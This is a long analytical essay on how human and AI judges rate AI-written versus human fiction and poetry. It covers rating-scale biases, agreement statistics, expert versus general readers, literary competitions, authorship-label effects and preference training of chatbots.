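Judges tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the works are. Researchers call this range-equalising bias. As a result, the same work can score differently depending on which other works are judged with it.

*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measured this bias with recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech generators but also some human speakers. Listeners in an earlier test had rated all the sources together from 1 to 5. The researchers had new listeners rate recordings from only the best half, roughly, then repeated the test with smaller and smaller groups of the best sources.

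| Sources in the test | Largest fall in one source's average rating | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (earlier test) | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the earlier test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those 11, many gave 1s, and the lowest-ranked source's rating fell by 1.28 points. But listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

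Narrowing the range also made it easier to tell good sources apart. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11, the number that differed significantly rose from 2 to 25. Part of this rise may come from differences in test design. In the earlier test, 304 listeners each rated one recording per source, while in the smallest test 24 listeners each rated 16. Repeated ratings from the same person aren't independent, but the significance test appears to have treated them as if they were.

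Cooper and Yamagishi describe comparing two works as the extreme case of narrowing the range. This helps explain why forced choice can reveal small differences.

The bias makes scores from different years hard to compare. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech generator Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, training data and test sentences also changed, so we can't attribute the whole fall to better competition. But an AI company that rates each new model only alongside its latest rivals could get the same scores year after year even as its models improve.

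The same could happen with fiction, where a story's rating also depends on the stories around it. Including a few fixed "anchor" works in every session helps, but Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores still shifted depending on the other samples. The best protection is to keep the whole set of works similar from one test to the next.

Judges can also leave part of a scale unused. *ODAQ* (2024), which collected ratings of audio quality, found that listeners tended to avoid the extremes of a 100-point scale. Average scores from 10 to 95 may therefore cover nearly the full range of quality the listeners considered possible.

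### Four methods on the same eight texts

Popp and colleagues tested whether the choice of method changes the result. They collected 20 answers to a factual question about listening tests from each of four AI models and kept each model's best and worst. Five people judged these eight texts with each of four methods: ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no questions, comparisons of pairs, and picking the best and worst of four. The researchers also collected spoken and written comments, making six methods in all.

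| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Yes or no | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Pairs | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best and worst of four | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

The last row follows the paper's scores, although its text puts Mistral last under that method too.

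GPT-4 came first under all four methods because it was the only model whose worst answer was usable. Luminous's best answer beat both of GPT-4's answers under every method, but its worst answer was little more than the letters A to E. Almost any method would give gibberish a low score, so GPT-4's consistent first place is weak evidence that the methods agree about quality in general.

The changes further down the ranking are weak evidence that the methods disagree. On the 1-to-5 scale, the other three models averaged 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72, and with five judges those gaps could easily be due to chance. Each method also had different judges, so differences between the judges could have changed the order. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five judges per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the models.

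The study is more informative about the judges' experience. Rating took 26 minutes on average and comparing pairs took 61, and three of the five people who compared pairs found the task tedious or exhausting. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option in between, such as "partly true". The researchers estimate that a full study of eight texts would need 13 judges for ratings and 187 for pairs, but estimates based on so few people are unreliable.

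### What a report should say about its scale

To interpret a report that an AI story "scored 3.8 out of 5," readers need the exact question, every label and number the judges saw, and the meaning of any middle answer. They also need to know how many judges gave each answer, what other works the judges saw in the session, and how the human reference scored in it.

A short report on the ferry stories could read: "We asked 100 readers which story was better and whether it was slightly or much better, with no option to call them equal. Each reader saw only these two stories. Sixty found the AI story slightly better, and 40 found the human story much better." Anyone reading this could calculate the win rate, decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better", and see that the researcher didn't ask whether either story was good.

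If the report also gives an average, it should state the number assigned to each answer and whether other reasonable numbers would change the result. Jo and colleagues recommend checking AI judges' scores on at least one other scale, which takes little extra work. With human judges, a researcher could randomly give half of them a different version of the scale and report both results.

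## Whose preferences should count?

A claim that AI work meets "human quality standards" can mean that most people like it or that trained judges approve of it. These results can be very different, and combining them into a single percentage can hide the difference. Suppose 80 general readers and 20 experts each choose between an AI story and a human one. The AI story wins 48 of the general readers' votes (60 percent) but only 5 of the experts' (25 percent). Its overall win rate of 53 percent looks close to parity, although general readers lean towards the AI story and experts prefer the human one by 3 to 1.

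The 53 percent preference for the AI story depends heavily on whom the researcher recruited. With equal numbers of readers and experts, it would be 42.5 percent, and most judgments favor the human story once experts make up more than 29 percent of the judges. In a representative sample of the reading public, it would be almost 60 percent, because trained writers are such a small part of that public.

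Chakrabarty and colleagues reported trained writers' and general readers' votes separately in their main results. If they had combined them, the prompted models' win rate on quality would also have been 53 percent, because general readers cast 19 of every 22 votes. They did combine the two groups when they broke the results down by author. Trained writers cast only 9 of the 72 votes on the quality of the AI's Marilynne Robinson imitation, so its 92 percent win rate mainly reflects general readers' preferences.

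### Do experts and general readers want different things?

Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether AI fiction is as good as human fiction. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences between readers explain much of this conflict. They reanalysed five public datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers | How often readers preferred AI |
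|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 122 film synopses, half by a small AI model and half by ordinary writers | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| HANNA | 1,056 stories, 960 by older AI systems and 96 by people | 10 crowd workers | Human stories scored higher |
| Confederacy | 65 comic stories, 60 by AI models and 5 by people | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| Pron vs Prompt | 180 film synopses, 120 by GPT-4 and 60 by the novelist Patricio Pron | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
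| TTCW | 48 stories, 36 by AI models and 12 from *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues started from the idea that a reader's liking for a text is a weighted sum of its features:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is a feature of the text, and each w is how much that reader cares about it. They estimated the readers' priorities in five steps:

1. A program measured 17 features of every text. These included sentence length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, range of topics, shifts in mood, and how predictable a language model found the words.
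2. The researchers added up each reader's scores for each text and rescaled the totals, so that the reader's least favourite text scored 0 and the favourite scored 1.
3. They paired up texts that the reader had scored differently and subtracted one text's features from the other's.
4. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the preferred text from these differences. It predicted choices better than a simpler model based on a weighted sum.
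5. They recorded how much each feature had helped the trees, which gave every reader a profile of 17 numbers. A clustering program then sorted the profiles into two groups without knowing who the readers were.

One group was mostly the business students and crowd workers, whose profiles gave more weight to sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and reading difficulty. The other was mostly the critics and professional writers, whose profiles gave more weight to themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood. The creative writing students were split between the two. Predictability had about the same weight in both groups.

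This account of the conflict is plausible, but the five datasets can't establish it, because the texts changed along with the readers. The business students compared AI with ordinary writers, while the experts compared it with Pron or *The New Yorker*. Business students might also have preferred Pron to GPT-4. The HANNA crowd workers also had no literary training, yet they gave human stories higher scores, probably because the AI systems were so weak. The 23 percent for Confederacy averages a dozen models of very different quality, and the same students gave GPT-4 higher scores on average than the human writers.

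The reader profiles have a similar weakness. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if it differs among the texts that person read. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, so a critic who preferred Pron's plots would seem to care about mood. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data what caused the preferences. Their measure of vocabulary should never fall below zero, but it averages −646 for the human synopses in the SLM data, so it is poor evidence that general readers value varied vocabulary.

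Chakrabarty and colleagues provide better evidence that readers differ, because they gave experts and general readers the same texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that the judges' written reasons differed too. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One general reader criticised an imitation of David Foster Wallace for its "unbearably long" sentences, although very long sentences are a known feature of his style.

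These reasons fit the broad division that Marco and colleagues found, but not all of its details. Marco and colleagues infer from the SLM data that general readers like longer and more complex sentences, but the general readers in the prose experiment asked for clarity and concision. The AI synopses that the business students preferred had longer sentences, but the students may have liked them for other reasons.

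### What does agreement measure?

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, has this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 pairs of stories, and Cara and Dan judge another 100.

| | Ana and Ben | Cara and Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the AI story | 35 | 65 |
| Both choose the human story | 35 | 5 |
| They choose differently | 30 | 30 |
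| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Ana and Ben each choose the AI story half the time. If they chose at random, both would pick the AI story in 25 percent of pairs and both would pick the human story in another 25 percent. Their kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Cara and Dan each choose the AI story 80 percent of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in 64 + 4 = 68 percent of pairs, only slightly less than the 70 percent in which they do agree.

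Researchers often call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, calls them arbitrary. The labels are also harder to interpret for art, because two readers who prefer different stories may both be reporting their tastes accurately.

Low agreement can mean that judges were careless or wanted different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the general readers "inconsistent", but the main paper attributes similarly low kappas to "inherently diverse tastes". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes how much people's views differ from how consistently each person expresses a view.

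Researchers can look for differences in taste by checking whether some groups of judges agree closely. Suppose every pair has an ornate story and a plain one, and half the judges always choose the ornate story while the other half always choose the plain one. Kappa will be close to 0 for the judges as a whole but 1 within each half. If the judges are all guessing, some groups will still agree more than the whole by luck. That agreement won't reliably recur, so researchers should test any groups they find on new pairs.

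The general readers in the prose experiment weren't all guessing. GPT-4o won 62 percent of the comparisons on quality, whereas random votes would have given it about 50 percent. Research on chatbot answers also suggests that carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which people disagreed about more than 30 percent of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

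High agreement can be misleading too. The expert judges in the prose experiment were 25 to 35 years old, lived in the United States and had nearly all studied in MFA programmes. They often praised or criticized the same things. For example, two of them objected to the same over-explaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux. They may both have noticed a real flaw, or both have learned the same rule against explaining too much. The 28 judges had also written the human excerpts, so their preference for human writing may partly have been a preference for their own literary circle's style.

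### How do literary competitions decide?

Literary competitions usually rely on a small panel that reads whole works and discusses them. Many panels can also decide that nothing deserves the prize, an option that a forced-choice test doesn't offer. A panel may also withhold a prize because its members are divided, not because every entry is bad. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no award for fiction because none of the three finalists won a majority of its votes.

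A large competition has to combine quick reading with close reading. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, describes how the prize handled more than 7,800 entrants. Readers from the literary industry prepared a longlist, and a panel of experts from different regions then chose the winners together. At least seven people read each winning story.

Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes judging a 2024 student competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), which accepted human, AI and mixed work. Park and two other literary scholars met to agree on guidelines, then read the 41 short stories without knowing how the students had made them. They scored the stories independently, met again to discuss them and added up the scores. They learned only after choosing a winner that 16 entries were human, 4 were AI and 21 were mixed.

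The winner, "Stargazers", was a mixed entry by Rachel Chang. She asked Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built a plot from its answers. She wrote a draft in Chinese and English, had Claude translate it, and revised the result. She also used Claude to expand descriptions of the scenery and the robot's changing emotions.

Her win is weak evidence that collaboration produces better stories, since just over half the entries were mixed and one of them would have won about half the time by chance. All four AI stories finished in the middle of the ranking. Park thinks this is because AI is good at what earns marks, such as tidy organisation and realistic dialogue. But the middle of this ranking was not a high standard, because most of the entrants had less than a year's experience of creative writing.

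The Municipal Library of Prague ran a competition each year from 2023 to 2025 for Czech short stories written with AI. Rosa, Liegertová and Linc report in *Lessons Learned from Organizing a Literary Competition of Short Stories* that six or seven judges read all the entries each year. The judges, who included librarians, authors and AI experts, were told to choose the stories they "subjectively like the best".

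Each judge put one story in first place, two in second, three in third, and so on down to six in sixth. A story earned 60 points divided by its place. With six judges, a story that one judge put first and the other five left unplaced would earn 60 points, the same as a story that all six put in sixth place. A different points scale could have produced different winners from the same rankings. A competition that wanted stories nobody disliked would have to give less weight to first places.

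The library named five winners every year, but the judges thought the best stories of the first two years were generally "bearable" rather than really good. By 2025 they found all of the top ten interesting. They thought the best could place near the top of a small amateur competition and around the middle of a large one with professional entrants. That estimate is better evidence of quality than the ranking, although it was informal and nobody tested it by entering the stories elsewhere.

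In the Prague competition, stories for which participants reported no human contribution came last in 2023. In 2025, when 53 people took part, such stories placed around 30th on average, and the best came 11th. The 2025 result is similar to the middling one at UCSB, but the Prague competition had no purely human entries, so we can't use it to compare AI with human writers.

Rosa and colleagues also had an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, score the stories. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the human judges' points in both 2023 and 2024, but at only 0.34 in 2025. It therefore predicted the panel's verdict least well when the stories were good enough to make the choice difficult.

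### Popular and expert judgement

The simplest argument for counting general readers' preferences is that most art is for them. A critic who calls a story clichéd hasn't shown that people who enjoy it are mistaken about their enjoyment. Experts also learn conventions, which change over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of American writing programmes, which taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and "find your voice" in the following two decades. A panel of experts from 1955 might have agreed with each other as closely as a panel today, but chosen different stories.

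The argument for counting experts' preferences is that experts notice more flaws, such as the mismatched images that Ozy Brennan criticized in *AIs can beat human fiction writers*. A reader who doesn't object to such a flaw may have missed it rather than decided it was unimportant. Those who favor general readers' preferences can reply that a flaw most people never notice does little harm.

Experts miss things too. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quotes comments by the writer Gwern Branwen about the contest. Gwern found that many of the stories could be read as allegories about powerless AI systems, and that most judges hadn't noticed. The judges may have read too quickly, or Gwern may have seen a pattern that the other readers had good reason to ignore.

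Researchers could test part of this dispute by asking general readers to choose between two stories, then having them reread both slowly and choose again. They could show some of the readers an expert's comments before the second choice. If careful rereading alone moved people towards the experts' choices, that would suggest that experts notice things other readers would care about. If people changed their minds only after seeing the comments, they might just be deferring to the expert. If they didn't change their minds at all, the disagreement would look more like a difference in taste.

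Whose preferences should count depends on the purpose of the test, so even a clear result wouldn't decide it. A publisher of holiday thrillers has good reason to ask people who buy thrillers. A literary magazine may want its editors' judgement, especially if its readers subscribe because they trust those editors.

Researchers who don't want to favour either side can report each group separately and describe exactly who was in it. They should choose the groups before seeing the results, since anyone who divides the readers in enough ways will eventually find a group that prefers AI. Each group also needs enough people. If 20 experts make one choice each and AI wins 25 percent of the time, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 47 percent. That is enough to show that the experts lean towards the human story, but not how strongly.

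### Volunteers, fans and paid readers

Many tests rely on volunteers, and having a large number of them doesn't make the sample representative. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* calls the newspaper quiz's method debatable, but still treats its 54 percent preference for AI as confirmation that "the writing gap has closed".

A small difference in who takes a quiz could produce that figure. Suppose a million readers see the quiz, and exactly half of them would prefer the AI passages. If 9.3 percent of those who would prefer AI take the quiz, but only 7.9 percent of the others do, 86,000 people will take it and 54 percent of them will prefer the AI passages. This could happen if people who like short, clear prose are also slightly more likely to enjoy online quizzes. There is no evidence that it did, but the large number of participants doesn't rule it out.

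The visitors to Lawrence's blog were even less typical, since many presumably came because they liked fantasy novels by Lawrence or the other authors. That probably helped the human stories, especially if fans recognised a favourite author's style. The AI stories scored higher anyway, perhaps because of the visitors' inexperience with very short fiction. One commenter who reads a lot of it ranked two human stories first and thought none of the eight came close to good work in the form. A test with regular readers of such fiction could have had a different winner.

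Paid participants are also a selected group. For the companion paper on AI prose, general readers had to be college-educated, be born in the United States or Britain, and have a perfect record on the recruitment website. These rules help exclude careless judges, but they also exclude most of the world's readers. The results show what educated, native-born Americans and Britons choose when paid to compare literary excerpts, which may differ from what they would choose to read for pleasure.

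## Do people choose the better work, or something else?

Judges can choose a story for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. People commonly suggest four reasons why AI work might win without being better. It may be easier to understand. Judges may favour whatever they believe a person wrote. Developers train chatbots on choices much like the ones in these tests, which may make the chatbots good at winning the tests but little else. Short extracts may also hide the weaknesses of AI writing.

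### Are AI poems just easier?

The main evidence for the first explanation comes from poetry. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now far out of date. They avoided each poet's most popular poems, and for the imitations they used the first five short poems ChatGPT wrote in each poet's style.

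In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and said whether a person or AI had written each one. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the other experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. The five AI poems scored 1.05 points higher on average for overall quality, and each scored higher than every human poem. The largest difference was in rhythm (1.17 points), and the AI poems did not score significantly higher for originality.

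Ten poems is a small sample, and each poet was represented by either a real poem or an imitation, so readers were comparing, for example, imitations of Byron and Plath with a real poem by T. S. Eliot. But Porter and Machery picked the poems at random. If authorship made no difference, all five AI poems would rank above the five human poems only once in 252 tries.

Porter and Machery think that people who rarely read poetry preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The AI imitation of Plath is about sadness, and the one of Byron is about a beautiful woman. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares a newspaper's readers to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When people in the identification test explained their answers, they complained that a human poem didn't make sense in 144 explanations, compared with 29 for AI poems. Porter and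 Machery think readers expected to like human poetry more, so when they liked a poem they concluded that a person had written it.

This is plausible, but Porter and Machery didn't measure how difficult each reader found each poem. Rhyme could explain some of the same results. In the full set of 100 poems, 89 percent of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with 40 percent of the human ones. Someone who thinks poems ought to rhyme could prefer the AI poems without finding the human ones hard, and rhyme explains the AI poems' large lead in rhythm at least as well as difficulty does. Researchers could test the difficulty explanation by giving some readers a plain summary of each poem before they rate it. If it is right, the AI's lead should shrink among those readers.

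Even if readers prefer a poem because it is easier to understand, they may not be wrong, since writing clearly takes skill. Their preference is a poor measure of quality only when they reject a poem they haven't understood, and those 144 explanations suggest that this happened fairly often.

### Do readers prefer what they think is human?

Read argues that people first guess from the style which text a person wrote, and then prefer that text because they want to prefer human writing. Porter and Machery think the order is the opposite, and that people take a poem for human because they like it. If Read is right, many preference tests measure which text people think is human, and AI wins them when its smooth prose fits people's mistaken idea of how humans write. Read expects tastes to shift as people learn to recognize AI prose. Some social media users are already suspicious of em dashes, and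 run-on sentences might one day become attractive as a sign that a person wrote them.

Porter and Machery's ratings are hard to reconcile with this argument. They told about a third of the raters that all ten poems were by humans, another third that all ten were by AI, and the rest nothing. People who believed either label had no reason to guess, so on Read's account they shouldn't have favoured the AI poems. The remaining third would then need to have rated the AI poems more than 3 points higher to produce the average lead of 1.05. A gap that large isn't credible, because even telling people that the poems were by humans instead of AI raised ratings by only 0.81.

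Guesses about who wrote each poem would explain less than a tenth of the AI poems' lead, assuming that a private guess affects a rating as much as an explicit label does. In the group that Porter and Machery told nothing about authorship, people guessed that a person wrote the AI poems roughly 11 percentage points more often than they did for the real human poems. If believing that a person wrote a poem adds 0.81 points to its rating, this difference explains about 0.09 points of the lead (0.11 × 0.81).

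Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested the link between the two judgments more directly. They showed 100 university students pairs of answers to the same question, one by AI and one from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit, websites where users vote on each other's posts. The students said which answer looked more like a real user's work and which they would "prefer to like or endorse". Every student judged every pair, and the researchers counted the majority verdicts.

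When the AI answered without examples to imitate or any later editing, the students found its answer less human-like in 93.3 percent of the 134 pairs, yet preferred it in 60.4 percent. The published percentages are enough to work out how the two verdicts combined:

| | Preferred the AI answer | Preferred the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer looked more human | 7 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Real answer looked more human | 74 pairs | 51 pairs |

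In more than half the pairs, the students preferred the answer that looked less human, which should be rare if people choose the answer they think a human wrote. Making the AI answers look more human also had little effect on preferences. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that rewrites the parts of an AI answer that explain too much. With this method, the share of pairs in which the AI answer looked more human than the human-written one rose from 6.7 to 31.1 percent, but the AI's share of preferences rose only from 60.4 to 67.4 percent, an increase small enough to be chance.

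The students answered both questions on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other. A student who had just called one answer more human may have felt freer to choose the other for the second question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. But the painting experiment by van Hees and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate groups, and there too, the AI images that people liked best tended to be the ones that others most easily identified as AI.

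Despite these results, Read's explanation may still hold for some kinds of writing. Readers may care a great deal whether a person wrote a poem, but not whether a person wrote advice about a boiler. The explanation is also more likely to apply when judges know that AI is involved, as they did in the New York Times quiz.

### What happens when the label changes?

Researchers can measure the effect of believed authorship by changing the label on the same work. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) did this with a forced choice. It used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 retold the incident in the same 30 styles, and 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a named style, such as "Cockney". Thirteen AI judges did the same task.

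| Labels | People chose the AI passage | AI judges chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. Averaging the two labelled conditions cancels out this effect, because the AI passage then carries the human label half the time. The AI's average win rate is 54.7 percent, almost the same as the 55.3 percent without labels. Guesses about authorship therefore probably added less than a point to its win rate in the blind test, where nothing on the page mentioned AI. People seem to have chosen the AI passages slightly more often because of something in the text, though it may not have been quality. The question was about matching a style, and GPT-4 may have followed its instructions more literally than Queneau would have.

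The labels moved the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as the human judges'. In a second experiment, 14 AI models judged passages written by all 14 and marked down work labelled as AI, whichever model had written it. AI judges should therefore compare stories without seeing the authors' names.

In *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effect of authorship labels by having people rate short stories rather than choose between them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely.

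According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026), the AI stories scored 6 percent higher than the human stories for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, while labeling a story as human-written added about 3 percent. If the two effects simply add together, a correctly labeled AI story would still score about 3 percent higher for quality than a correctly labeled human story. According to the publisher's statement, quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), AI stories got the highest ratings when readers thought a person had written them, which fits this pattern.

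The label effect is more reliable than the AI's lead because the same stories appeared under both labels. The AI's lead depends on only three stories from each side, so different stories could easily have changed it.

Sears and Weisberg also asked 905 other people to read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and identify the human one. About 52 percent were right in one experiment and 40 percent in another. Readers there who wanted to favour the human story would have picked the AI one most of the time. This is the mistake Read describes, though it doesn't explain most of the AI's success elsewhere.

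The penalty for an AI label is hard to remove. In University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg, a co-author of a set of experiments with writing by ChatGPT, says the researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but "nothing reliably reduced the bias". PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* appears to describe the same experiments. Thousands of people read poems and stories in different tones, about humans, aliens, animals or robots, and the label lowered the ratings throughout. In University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers also marked down stories they believed were by AI even when a person had written them.

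"Bias" may be the wrong word for some of this, because a reader can reasonably care whether the author of a story about grief has ever lost anyone. One commenter on Read's essay points out that lead tastes sweet, so people might enjoy it in a blind taste test and still have good reason to refuse it once they know what it is. Berg says that readers find work less authentic if they think AI was involved. They are hardly mistaken when AI did write it.

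But Porter and Machery's raters also gave poems lower marks for rhythm when they thought AI had written them. A poem's rhythm doesn't depend on who wrote it, so at least some of the penalty is either a mistake or a way of expressing disapproval.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but made no detectable difference to how long they spent reading, or to how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The experiment may have missed a small difference. But if people rate a story lower and still want to know how it ends, their ratings may reflect their opinion of AI more than their enjoyment of the story.

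### Are chatbots trained to win these tests?

Read also points out that these tests resemble a stage of chatbot training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, which scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

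This process can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Suppose people choose smooth prose over rough prose 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which developers often use for this purpose, smooth prose gets a score 0.41 higher. Developers usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its original way of writing. If β (the Greek letter beta) is the strength of that penalty, the best compromise is:

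new odds of smooth prose = old odds × exp(0.41/β)

Suppose the chatbot originally wrote smooth prose half the time, so the old odds are 1. If β is 1, it now writes smooth prose 60 percent of the time, matching people's choices. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and it writes smooth prose 98 percent of the time, even though people chose rough prose 40 percent of the time. Cameron Jones, a psychologist quoted by Il Foglio, similarly says the models learn to be average and inoffensive enough to appeal to almost everyone.

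Chatbots trained on people's preferences have had practice at winning side-by-side comparisons that most novelists haven't. The larger worry is that training and testing may have the same biases. If people tend to choose confident prose over subtle prose, training will make the chatbot's prose more confident, and a preference test will count this as an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues found such a difference between the answers AI models write to be popular and the answers people vote for. In their collection of 1.17 million real answers, the more popular ones tended to be more memorable and emotional, and had slightly less explicit reasoning. When the researchers asked AI models for more popular answers, the models added claims, evidence and explanations. Yet the students preferred the AI answers to real ones when they saw them side by side. The AI's thorough style may therefore do better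 in a forced choice than with people browsing a website. Some AI answers may also have won because they were compared with weak real ones, since the study's real answers ranged from the least to the most popular. Votes aren't a pure measure of quality either, because they depend partly on who happens to see an answer.

Training a chatbot on people's choices doesn't by itself make those choices mistaken. A cook who adjusts a soup each time diners taste it will make a soup that they like more, and they aren't wrong to like it. Such training is a problem only if people were choosing for poor reasons. For example, if they reject difficult poems without understanding them, a chatbot trained on their choices will learn to avoid difficulty.

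The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues also suggests that preference training doesn't fully explain AI's wins. Fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to continue the authors' prose rather than to please judges, yet judges chose its writing more often afterward. If AI won only because of preference training, moving the model away from its usual style should have made it lose more. But some effect of the preference training may have remained. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after preference training, with the same human stories and judges.

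### What do short extracts leave out?

In the 1920s the literary critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the authors' names and asked them to comment. A reader commenting on Read's essay called this a direct ancestor of the New York Times quiz. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent, much as Porter and Machery's readers did a century later. All the poems were by people, so readers can prefer the simpler of two poems even when neither is by AI and they aren't guessing whether one is.

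The commenter thinks that removing the poets' names made real judgement impossible. Richards, in his book about the experiment, *Practical Criticism* (1929), put much of the blame on how the students read. Many couldn't work out a poem's plain sense, and others fell back on stock responses. Adding the names might only have hidden these problems, since a student could praise a poem because John Donne wrote it without understanding it any better.

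Richards's students at least had whole poems and about a week to read them. The Times quiz used single paragraphs, and the commenter argues that this hides the real weakness of AI writing, which is controlling a story over a longer stretch. A plain sentence on page 20 of a novel may contain a clue that matters on page 280. Someone who reads only page 20 has no reason to admire that sentence, and may prefer an AI paragraph in which every sentence is written to impress.

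The objection about missing context is strong for extracts from novels but weaker for short works. The AI stories in Lawrence's test were complete, and *Bot or not* also used short stories. AI scored higher on average in both, so missing context can't explain those results.

Evidence about whole books is harder to interpret. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI writing sold less well than human ones. This is the reverse of what general readers chose in tests with excerpts. But sales are a poor measure of literary quality, because people buy a book before reading it. People who write with AI may also spend less on covers and publicity. A study like this will also count a book as human if it shows no signs of AI, even if AI wrote all of it.

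A blind test of whole novels would be possible but expensive. A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so comparing two would take a judge more than 13 hours. At $12 an hour, roughly the rate Porter and Machery paid, each comparison would cost about $160. Judging 50 pairs with five judges each would cost $40,000. Commissioning 50 human novels would cost far more, so researchers could instead ask publishers for accepted but unreleased manuscripts, which judges also couldn't recognize. The researchers could let judges stop reading whenever they liked and record how far they got, to learn which novels people wanted to finish as well as which they preferred.
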